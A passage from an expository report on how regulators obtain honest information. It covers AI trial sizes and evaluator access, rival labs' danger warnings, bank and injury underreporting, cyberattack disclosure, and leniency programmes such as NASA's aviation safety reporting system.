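where κ is the number of users needed to be sure of an answer, and α, which is at most 1, measures how much a small trial can reveal. If κ is one million, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative when α is 0.5, but only a 1% chance when α is 1. If κ is the whole population, only a full release is sure to give an answer.

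Rare harms are close to this last case. Suppose an algorithm is equally likely to be harmless or to cause a disaster for one user in a million. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of revealing a dangerous algorithm. If no disaster occurs, the probability that the algorithm is dangerous falls only from 50% to 49.7%. The trial would need about three million users to have a 95% chance of revealing a dangerous algorithm.

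Very large harms are also a problem for the model, because it assumes that the developer can reverse a release and that a withdrawn algorithm does no further damage. These assumptions fail if a single failure during the trial could be catastrophic, or if the developer has published the model's weights. Some harms also appear only at scale. A few thousand users of a social media algorithm cannot polarise an electorate, so a trial of that size would not show whether millions could. The model allows short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, and some uncertainty to remain after the trial, but it assumes that an informative trial provides useful evidence about the long run.

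A regulator can hire experts to try to make a system fail, which is known as red-teaming, rather than wait for a rare failure to happen by chance. Guerreiro and colleagues count this as a form of trial. How well it works depends on how much access the experts have. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that restricting outside evaluators' access makes them miss more dangers. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and no safe model fails the test. If evaluators with full access catch 90% of the dangerous models, about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous. If restricted access lowers the catch rate to 50%, that figure rises to 33%. A developer that controls access therefore also influences how reliably a pass indicates that a model is safe.

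### Warnings between rival laboratories

Developers sometimes have a reason to exaggerate a danger, because a laboratory gains an advantage if it persuades its rival to slow down. The rival may therefore dismiss a genuine warning as a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

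In the model, fear of falling behind leads both laboratories to demand so much evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can also destroy trust in the evidence the two share. A warning is most credible when the laboratory receiving it is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

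Selecting which results to disclose can make genuine results misleading. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 5% of the time even when a model is harmless. If a laboratory ran three such tests and all three were alarming, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it ran sixty and showed only the three alarming ones, they would not be evidence of danger, because a harmless model would produce three on average. A rival that can verify the three results but does not know how many tests were run cannot tell which case it is looking at. Running the tests itself would solve this, but the rival would then have less need of the warning.

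This limits unravelling too. Even unforgeable evidence may mislead a regulator that does not know how the firm selected it. A rule requiring laboratories to register each test before running it would help, provided they could not run others in secret.

### Certificates or random audits

A regulator that cannot check every claim can ask an independent assessor to certify the facts, or accept firms' reports and audit some of them at random. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* compares the two. A certificate has a fixed cost, and the assessor needs legal authority and access to the firm's records. The cost of auditing depends on how much a firm could gain by lying. If an undetected lie gains the firm G, and an audit both corrects the lie and brings a fine of F, the regulator must audit at least a share

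(G + δ)/(F + G)

of reports, where δ is a safety margin in case it has underestimated the gain.

Suppose the largest fine the regulator can collect is $40 million, the margin is $1 million and an audit costs $2 million. If a lie gains the firm $10 million, the regulator must audit 22% of reports, at an average cost of $440,000 per report. If a lie gains the firm $60 million, the regulator must audit 61%, at an average of $1.22 million. An $800,000 certificate would cost more than auditing in the first case and less in the second.

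In the model, firms gain more from lying as the risky activity grows, so the regulator must pay for more audits if it allows more of the activity. It therefore sets a higher charge on the activity when it relies on audits than when it relies on certificates, even though it learns the same facts from both. Audits work only if the regulator has committed to carrying them out. With certificates, an assessor checks the facts every time, so firms do not have to trust the regulator to keep auditing.

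## Whether costly reports mean fewer incidents or fewer reports

Regulators lack the resources to certify or audit everything, so they usually learn of incidents from the firms themselves. When a report brings a fine or a higher premium, supporters of report-contingent rules expect firms to take more care, while critics expect them to report less. Because either response would lower the number of reported incidents, a fall in that number doesn't show which side is right.

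Suppose an industry has 100 injuries a year. Employers report 80 of them, and hospitals treat 40. A new charge on each report then cuts the number of reports to 60:

| | Injuries | Employers' reports | Hospital cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| After, if employers prevent injuries | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| After, if employers hide injuries | 100 | 60 | 40 |

An independent count, such as the one from hospitals, distinguishes between the last two rows. Without such a count, researchers can compare reports of minor and severe incidents, since severe ones are harder to hide. If nearly all the missing reports concern minor incidents, concealment is the more likely explanation. Researchers can also study a change in the charge that affected some firms and not others. This shows how strongly firms respond, but not whether they are taking more care or reporting less, so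 this method works best combined with one of the other two.

A firm that understated its risk before an incident has another reason to hide the incident, but nearly all the studies examine one kind of report at a time.

### Banks that understate trading risk

Banks offer a fairly clean test, because the losses on a bank's trading portfolio depend on market movements. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its reported value at risk. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however risky the portfolio is, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher estimate. Extra exceptions are therefore a sign that a bank understated its risk, rather than that it took more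 risk.

Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter over 497 bank-quarters, close to what accurate models would produce. But they had more exceptions after quarters they had begun with little equity, when a lower capital requirement was worth most to them. A one-standard-deviation fall in equity led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall led to 4.35 more.

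Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its value at risk by about 20%, which reduced its capital requirement for trading by the same proportion. In 2008 that requirement averaged $1.7 billion, or 4.1% of a bank's core capital, so an average bank's requirement would have fallen by about $330 million.

A weak bank might simply have a bad model, so Begley and colleagues used the penalty schedule to address this possibility. The fifth exception in a year brings closer scrutiny as well as a higher multiplier. A bank with no more than three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay below five and has a strong reason to be cautious. A bank with four to eight expects the scrutiny anyway and has less to lose from another exception. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and the second averaged 2.38. Among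 banks closer to the threshold, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

The comparison relies on only 24 observations above the line, and a run of past exceptions may itself indicate a bad model. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly exactly where the penalty does. They also find that low equity has a larger effect above the line, though this result is only marginally significant in the full sample.

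From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, which suggests that they were reporting too much risk. They understated their risk during the crisis, when a surcharge the next year did little to deter a bank that needed capital immediately.

Detection was only partly independent of the banks. They did not control market prices, but they counted and published their own exceptions, and the sample included only banks whose filings gave enough detail. Supervisors could get a clearer answer by running every bank's actual portfolio through one common model before and after a change in the multiplier. The common model would show less risk if a higher multiplier made banks more careful, whereas only the banks' own figures would fall if it made them less honest.

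### Two banks, one borrower

Loans allow a closer comparison, because several banks may estimate the risk of the same borrower. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) made this comparison in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, the study that Leitner and Yilmaz cite. It covers 45 large German banks from 2008 to 2012, when the banks were moving their loans to the new capital rules.

Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks, and each estimates the chance that it will default within a year. The first bank has already moved its loan to the new rules, so a lower estimate reduces the capital it needs. The second has not, so its estimate doesn't affect its capital. Behn and colleagues found that the first bank's estimate was typically 22% to 29% lower. If the second bank reported 1%, the first would report between 0.71% and 0.78%. The lower estimate reduced the capital requirement for a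 typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The banks' loan books as a whole show the same gap:

| | Loans still under the old rules | Loans under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were riskier. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the capital required for loans under the new rules would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

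Banks did not lower their estimate for an existing loan when it moved to the new rules. The understatement was concentrated in newer loans. By 2010, it was about one percentage point larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new incentive made the models less accurate, and they do not allege fraud. An inspector looking for altered figures might therefore have found nothing wrong.

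This study comes closest to ruling out greater care as the explanation. The reform was meant to steer banks towards safer borrowers, and banks did lend more to firms that they rated as safe. But they understated risk most for those firms, and the new loans were at least as risky as loans made under the old rules. Banks with less capital to spare, which had more to gain from understating risk, also understated it more.

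Borrowers default regardless of what their bank predicted, so the detection of defaults was largely independent of those predictions, although banks could delay recognising losses. Some doubt remains because supervisors decided which portfolios moved first. They approved the better models first, which should have reduced the understatement, but choosing portfolios at random would have removed the doubt.

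### Premiums that rise after an injury

Workers' compensation insurance pays the medical bills and lost wages of people injured at work. Under *experience rating*, an employer with more past claims than similar employers pays a higher premium. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, calculate that one claim of $3,700 could add $12,000 to a small Californian employer's premiums over three years. An employer that persuaded the worker not to claim and paid the $3,700 itself would save $8,300.

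California exempts the smallest employers from experience rating, so researchers can see what happens when an employer first becomes subject to it. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by the state's insurance rating bureau, found that claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more at newly rated employers than at similar unrated ones. The effect lasted for the three years studied.

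Zhang and colleagues also looked at employers whose claims record had changed from better than average to worse, which usually raises the premium. Claims at these employers fell sharply even before the new premium applied, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. They therefore measured the effect only from the year before the change. By the third year, claims had fallen 8% more than at other rated employers, and 15% more in construction. These effects are substantial, but they are measured in claims, so they would look the same whether employers had prevented injuries or discouraged workers from claiming.

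Neuhauser and colleagues tried to distinguish fewer incidents from fewer reports by looking at the severity of claims. Cheap claims are easier to hide, and employers gain more from hiding them relative to their cost, so concealment should raise the average cost of reported claims. In preliminary results from about 380,000 observations, newly experience-rated employers had 8.4% fewer claims by the third year on one measure, and the average cost per claim did not change. Neuhauser and colleagues concluded that experience rating had improved safety and not merely reduced reporting.

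The test is good, but it needs precise estimates. If employers had hidden 8.4% of claims, and those claims cost half the average, the average cost of the remaining claims would have risen by less than 5%. The slides presenting the results give no margin of error for the estimate of zero. Employers might also have hidden small claims while cutting the cost of larger ones, for example by bringing injured workers back sooner, and the two effects on average cost could cancel out.

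Evidence from Ontario gives some reason to suspect this. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007, when the province sharply increased the degree of experience rating for all of them. Claims fell, but they had already been falling, and there was no unaffected group for comparison. The Institute for Work & Health concluded in *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) that employers seemed to concentrate more on managing claims and accommodating injured workers than on prevention.

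Research on Dutch disability insurance shows why it helps to measure what employers do as well as what they report. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* cites Koning's finding that a rise in an employer's premium reduced new disability claims by 15% in the following year. But the paper itself finds no significant effect of experience rating on whether employers adapted the work of people on long-term sick leave. Employers may have acted before the illness became long-term, or may not have understood how their premiums worked.

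### How many injuries go unreported

Workers as well as employers keep injuries off the record. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to managers or the compensation system. The range is wide partly because some studies asked about needle injuries and others about back pain. Workers said they didn't report because they feared the consequences, found the process too much trouble, or thought of pain as part of the job. Many of these injuries would go unreported even if claims had no effect on premiums.

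Workers with more severe injuries are much more likely to file a claim. In a Michigan study by Biddle that Kyung and colleagues include, 68% of workers with work-related pain from repetitive strain filed no claim. The share was 45% among those who lost working time and 27% among those who missed more than a week. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* similarly found that about 64% of injured workers received no compensation in 2010, compared with 20% of those whose injury kept them off work for more than a week.

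Independent records give a better estimate of the total than surveys do. The main American count of workplace injuries is a federal survey based on employers' logs. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* describes a study that matched cases from this survey with compensation claims in six states. Among injuries that led to time off work, almost 340,000 were missing from the survey, over 180,000 were missing from the compensation systems, and about 69,000 were missing from both. For California, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* cites an estimate that compensation records captured about 75% of such injuries in 2007 and 2008.

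Researchers can estimate the number missing from both records by a method that ecologists use to count animals. In Sweden, one register held 70,063 injuries and another held 44,075, with 31,189 in both. The first register had therefore captured 71% of the injuries in the second. If it captured the same share of all injuries, the total was

70,063 × 44,075 ÷ 31,189 ≈ 99,000

The two registers together listed 82,949 injuries, so about 16,000 were in neither. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* puts that number at 13,522 after adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth. Among workers in precarious jobs, 22.6% of injuries went unreported, compared with 15% among those in standard jobs.

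The method assumes that an injury's chance of appearing in one register does not depend on whether it appears in the other. An employer that keeps an injury out of both breaks this assumption and makes the estimate too low, so the method is least reliable where employers conceal injuries most deliberately. Severe events are not always a reliable benchmark either. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* found that individual Norwegian registers missed even some deaths, and that one weakness was differing definitions of an accident.

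Underreporting can also make dangerous workplaces look safe. A study by Probst and colleagues, cited in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, found that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one. At these rates, an organisation with a poor safety climate could have 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a good climate and report the same number. An insurer that based premiums on reported claims would then charge both the same.

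None of these counts shows how much of the gap is due to premiums. To find out, researchers could match claims at newly rated Californian employers with emergency-room records. A 17% fall in claims would mean safer workplaces if emergency visits for work injuries fell by a similar amount, and concealment if they did not fall at all. Hospitals would have to record the cause of each injury without relying on the employer.

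Doctors' reports can also discourage concealment. Newfoundland and Labrador pays for prompt medical reports of workplace injuries, which often reach the compensation board before the worker's claim does. An Institute for Work & Health briefing says this is thought to deter employers from suppressing claims, but that no Canadian jurisdiction has a systematic way to identify every suppressed claim.

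### Cyberattacks that investors hear about late

A company can hide a cyberattack more easily than an injury such as a broken leg. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In another 47, the company knew of the attack for at least two days and said nothing until someone else found out. Companies dismissed most of the remaining attacks as immaterial.

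Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders discovered one that it had withheld. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

They also use Dye's theory of disclosure to estimate when managers disclose attacks. Investors who hear nothing discount a company's value by the chance that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager discloses any attack that would do less damage than this discount. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and that limit, the limit is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by 3.56%, the average damage from hidden attacks, gives about 40%, so managers disclose when investors already see a 40% chance that an attack has occurred. Investors are rarely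 that suspicious, so silence usually reduces a company's value less than disclosure would.

The difference in share prices has other possible explanations. Investors may have been punishing the cover-up as well as the attack, although two other measures of severity, including an index based on the type and number of records stolen, gave the same result. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a severe attack, so the 47 withheld attacks that were discovered may be worse than the ones that stayed hidden. Those 47 are about a quarter of the 190 known attacks, but the share that companies withheld overall is unknown because nobody knows how many stayed hidden.

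Fear of lawsuits both discourages and encourages disclosure. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically and are probably the real reason firms stay silent. But shareholders can also sue over withheld information, which is why the companies that disclosed were more likely to be in high-technology industries, where the risk of litigation is high.

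Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack if state law clearly required them to report it. This does not show that companies reported more attacks or suffered fewer. To find that out, researchers could count disclosures and stolen customer records offered for sale online before and after a state raised its penalties. Both would decline if companies had become more careful, but only disclosures would decline if companies had become more secretive.

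### Reports that nobody writes

Lawyers who stop forensic investigators from sharing their findings after a cyberattack may also stop them from writing those findings down, since opponents in American lawsuits can demand to see any report. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role in these investigations partly to their supposed ability to keep the findings confidential.

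For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 practitioners, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators and 16 who worked in insurance. Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommendations on paper. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims. Most insurers accepted the lack of reports as being in their interest, but a minority of underwriters objected that they could not learn which precautions worked.

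One lawyer described what happened after a court ruling over a report on a data breach at the bank Capital One made such reports riskier to write. About 75% of this lawyer's cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and fewer than 25% did afterwards. Greater care can't explain the drop, because not writing a report doesn't make an attack less likely. But these figures are one person's estimate, and nobody has calculated how much a typical report adds to a company's legal costs. Woods and colleagues also warn that the people they interviewed had an interest in not blaming their own profession.

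The investigators in these cases are outsiders, but the company's lawyers control what they record, so the insurer does not get independent information from them. Woods and colleagues suggest that legislators could protect forensic reports from use in lawsuits, much as aviation authorities protect some safety reports, and in return require companies to document and share specific evidence. But this protection would make it harder for customers whose data was stolen to prove negligence. Governments could instead fund their own investigations, as the United States does for transport accidents.

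Insurers already have some power to demand better information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. To avoid repeating this with AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer could test the idea by requiring reports for a randomly chosen half of its claims and comparing how often customers in each half were attacked again. It would have to detect those attacks itself, such as by scanning customers' systems, because customers who expected to need a report might stop filing claims.

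## Whether regulators keep promises about how reports will be used

Legal protection for a forensic report, or for an employer that reports an injury, encourages disclosure only if the people reporting expect the protection to last. Sceptics expect regulators to break such promises, because a regulator that has read a report will want to act on it. Others agree that regulators will be tempted but argue that institutions can prevent this, for example by sending reports to a body that cannot punish anyone.

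Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting, under which the reduced fine r can be at most pF, takes for granted that the regulator keeps its promise. Suppose instead that the firm thinks the regulator will keep it with probability k and will otherwise charge the full fine, F. Reporting then costs the firm kr + (1 − k)F on average, so the firm reports only if

k ≥ (1 − p) / (1 − r/F)

| Chance of detection | Trust needed if reporters pay nothing | Trust needed if reporters pay 10% of the full fine |
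|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | No level is enough |

Leniency is most useful for incidents that outsiders would never discover, and these are also the ones for which firms need the most trust.

### Ways to make leniency credible

A regulator can make its promise harder to break in several ways:

| Device | How it restrains the regulator | Main weakness |
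|---|---|---|
| A separate body receives the reports | The regulator does not learn who reported | It can still investigate the same incident from other evidence |
| Removal of names | After the body destroys the originals, nobody can trace the reporter | Nobody can trace a fault to a particular firm either |
| Immunity in a statute | Only the legislature can withdraw it | It may protect careless firms |
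| Confidentiality | The regulator may not pass reports to the public or to litigants | A court may order their release |
| A published penalty schedule | Firms can see and challenge any departure from it | The agency can usually rewrite it |
| Reputation | A broken promise costs the regulator future reports | It restrains only officials who value those reports |

Firms must trust a regulator most when its reputation is what backs its promise, because the regulator keeps both the information and the power to use it. Removing names from reports requires the least trust once the originals are gone. The longest-running American example combines several of these methods.

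### A safety programme that pilots did not trust

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

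The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, started a reporting programme in spring 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to the FAA's earlier research on near misses, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting system from 1968 to 1971 that offered immunity. It revoked the immunity after about a year. The number of reports then fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the system.

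The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding. Under the original procedure, NASA forwarded a report with the reporter's name only if it concerned a crime or an accident. For other reports, an analyst could call the reporter for details before removing everything that might identify them. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours, and destroyed the original 45 days after filing it. Like the neutral mediator in the theory of communication, NASA filters what the regulator learns, but to hide who reported rather than to blur how serious the danger is.

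The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. The system's designers had expected 2,000 a year and received more than 5,000. Since the FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975, the increase suggests that pilots cared about who received their reports as well as what the FAA promised. But the pilots' and controllers' organisations may also have contributed to the increase, because they recommended the new system to their members and had not recommended the old one.

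### The FAA tries to withdraw immunity

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end the immunity but keep reporters' names secret. At the time, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, even if other people had seen the violation. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

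John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed these figures. In 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. In another 40%, Burton found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. Excluding both groups leaves about 37 blocked cases in two years. The system's managers also checked about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of these, the waiver did not apply and the FAA could have acted, but its staff apparently did not know the rules.

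Bond also argued that the reports told the FAA little it did not already know. An official who believes this has little to lose by discouraging people from filing them, so concern for the FAA's reputation alone would not have saved the immunity. Pressure from Congress and from pilots' and controllers' organisations led to a compromise. The immunity survived, but it now covered only the person who filed the report, and that person had to prove they had filed it within 10 days. The FAA could still investigate and record a violation, but it could not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. It also wrote its promise not to use the reports for discipline into federal regulations.

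This history partly supports both sides. The FAA tried to take back its promise once the promise became inconvenient, and it partly succeeded. But Eisenbraun records no breach of confidentiality in more than 17,000 reports, and the institutions around the FAA prevented it from ending the immunity entirely.

### What a report protects now

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the current terms. The FAA waives fines and suspensions if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have no violation on record in the previous five years, and must file a report within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have noticed it.

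The two parts of the promise have different legal force. A federal regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The waiver of penalties is only in an FAA advisory circular, which an agency can usually change more easily than a regulation.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the monthly number now generally exceeds 10,000, although it was only 8,846 in February 2026. It also says the total has passed 2.3 million. Some of this growth reflects easier filing rather than greater trust, since people can now file online and airlines' own reporting programmes send reports to NASA electronically. The number of reports also depends on air traffic, and it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

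The mix of people filing reports has also changed. Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of roughly the first 14,000 reports, but only 3% of those filed in February 2026. One likely reason is that the waiver no longer applies to them because they have a separate programme (NASA, 2017).

### How surveillance and immunity affect reporting

*Understanding Accident Precursors* (Tamuz, 2004), a review that draws on air safety studies from 1987 and 2001, describes how the number of reports rises and falls with people's perceived incentives to report, such as immunity. A pilot who reports a near miss to the FAA's own collision-reporting system can be punished on the basis of that report, but may qualify for a waiver of punishment by reporting the same event to NASA.

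Better surveillance can also bring in more reports, even if pilots trust NASA no more than before and fly just as safely. By 1986, the FAA had introduced computers in air traffic control centres that automatically detected when aircraft came too close together. If the computer has recorded a violation, the pilot has more to gain from the waiver. For example, if a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000, filing a report would save the pilot $1,000 on average when the chance of detection is 10%, and $9,000 when it is 90%.

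Tamuz found that some pilots send NASA a terse note saying they strayed from their assigned altitude, apparently only to avoid punishment. Others admit a violation but explain in detail how it could have led to an accident. A third group describes dangers that involved no violation, so these pilots gain nothing from immunity.

The computers give more reliable counts than voluntary reports, but they reveal less about causes. They also detect only what their designers defined as an error. Definitions can limit human reports too. Controllers did not report one near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the formal definition of a controller's error.

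A regulator can sometimes win pilots' trust without an intermediary. In the 1990s, American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA set up a joint programme to examine reports. When a report reveals an unintentional violation, the FAA issues an administrative reprimand instead of a punishment. Because the airline knows the report concerns its own operations, it can retrain the pilot or rewrite a confusing procedure. NASA's reports leave out the airline's name, so airlines cannot use them this way, but the reports can reveal patterns across the industry that a single airline would mistake for isolated events.

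### The EPA's offer to companies that audit themselves

The EPA's audit policy relies on a published schedule of reduced fines, with no intermediary and no anonymity for the company. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble* points out that the policy is a formal agency statement, not a law. The policy also assures companies that the EPA will not refer disclosed violations for criminal prosecution, but *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* describes this assurance as loose. The policy excludes repeat violations and does not promise fewer inspections. Even so, nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under it between 1997 and 2003.

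In earlier work, Toffel and Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the government had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. The EPA encouraged this response. For example, it wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to disclose violations before it stepped up inspections. The evidence on whether inspections lead to disclosure is mixed, but in theory they should, because a company that expects inspectors to find its violation anyway needs much less trust in the promise of leniency before reporting it.

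Toffel and Short also found that regulators inspected companies less often after they disclosed. The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* concluded that this was warranted on the whole because the companies' compliance later improved. However, the 2008 version found strong evidence of lighter scrutiny and fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution only among facilities with clean records.

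The EPA thus gave companies a benefit it had refused to promise. It had good reason to, because disclosure by a company with a clean record suggested that inspectors would find more violations elsewhere. An EPA official also told one of the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on companies that took part. But companies can't count on this kind of restraint when a disclosure gives the regulator a reason to be stricter.

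### Swedish boilers that did better than required

In 1992, Sweden introduced a national tax on nitrogen oxide emissions that applied only to large boilers. Local authorities also set a separate emission limit for each boiler. When firms that paid the tax emitted less than their limits allowed, they revealed that they could have met stricter ones. This gave regulators a reason to tighten the limits, and local authorities were free to use what they had learned when they revised them.

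Ambec and Coria compared 516 taxed boilers with 223 untaxed ones, using limits set between 1980 and 2012:

| | Taxed boilers | Untaxed boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of limits revised | 60% | 41% |
| Average tightening at a revision (milligrams per megajoule) | 39 | 24 |
| Average years between revisions | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Taxed boilers were larger than untaxed ones and belonged to different industries, which may explain some of the gap. After allowing for size, industry, county and year, Ambec and Coria still found that regulators revised taxed boilers' limits more often. The tightening was larger for taxed boilers only at the first revision, by about 40%. Over all revisions, the tax had no clear effect on the size of the tightening. Regulators may have learned most of what they needed the first time, or they may later have applied the same demands to untaxed boilers.

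The clearest evidence of ratcheting comes from comparing taxed boilers with each other. Regulators were more likely to revise a boiler's limit if its emissions had been below that limit by more than the median margin. Among boilers already running in 1992, they also tightened the limits of such boilers by 17 milligrams per megajoule more than those of other boilers, a difference of about a quarter of the average limit. In the full sample of taxed boilers, the extra tightening was smaller and not statistically significant.

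In Ambec and Coria's theoretical model, more firms would reveal low costs if the regulator could commit to a gentler revision. A guaranteed interval between revisions would also help. Suppose a plant saves 1 million kronor a year in tax, after the cost of the cuts, by emitting less than its limit allows, but this leads at the next revision to a stricter limit that costs it 1.5 million a year from then on. Suppose also that the plant values money in any year at 90% of the same sum a year earlier. If the revision comes after six years, the plant does better to hide that it can cut emissions cheaply. If the regulator guarantees ten years, the plant does better to make the cuts now. The regulator would have to wait longer to tighten the limit, but it would get information that the plant would otherwise hide.

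### What leniency costs

Promises of leniency can weaken deterrence. By Bond's figures, immunity blocked 116 of 440 possible enforcement actions, or 26%. Burton's objections would reduce that to 37, or about 8%. Neither figure measures whether pilots became more careless because they expected filing a form to protect them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* cites a 2004 report in which Congress's audit office noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the programme's effectiveness. The present rules limit the loss of deterrence by excluding deliberate violations and denying the waiver to anyone with a recent violation on record.

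Confidentiality makes it harder for the public to check on the regulator. After the government fired most of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA repeatedly cited a fall in reported near misses as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA then raised its count of near misses from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, according to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*. These reports had gone to the FAA's own system, and if they had been exempt from disclosure, the error might have lasted much longer.

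NASA publishes many of its reports without names, so outsiders can look for common dangers but cannot tell which airline is careless. NASA also cannot make the FAA act on a warning. Skilled pilots reported nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. Tamuz writes that the information did not reach the right decision-makers at the FAA, which took no corrective action until several accidents had occurred.

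Too little confidentiality also causes problems. At a Senate hearing in 2026, the head of an association of airport executives said that others withhold safety information from airports because open-records laws might make it public. The association wants Congress to restrict what airports may release. AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don't Talk About* reports these concerns, but notes that airports use public money and that safety oversight can't be entirely secret. A possible compromise is to keep the original reports confidential but require airports to publish the hazards they identify and what they did about them.

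A regulator has more reason to break its promise after a disaster. Suppose it would lose 10 in future information by punishing someone who reported a violation, and would normally gain 1 from the punishment. It would keep its promise, but if hundreds of people died and public anger raised the gain to 50, it would break it. Excluding accidents from the start, as the NASA system does, avoids a promise that the regulator probably could not keep. The exclusion gives people involved in an accident less reason to be candid, although investigators will examine the accident anyway.

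Even a regulator that keeps its word cannot bind the courts. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that judges and tribunals are increasingly putting litigants' interests ahead of the confidentiality of safety reports. But its general counsel said in a presentation, according to the Foundation's summary, that aviation would not and should not have absolute protection from criminal law. A regulator's promise is easier to believe if it admits this limit, although it then offers less protection.

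### Evidence that people believe a promise

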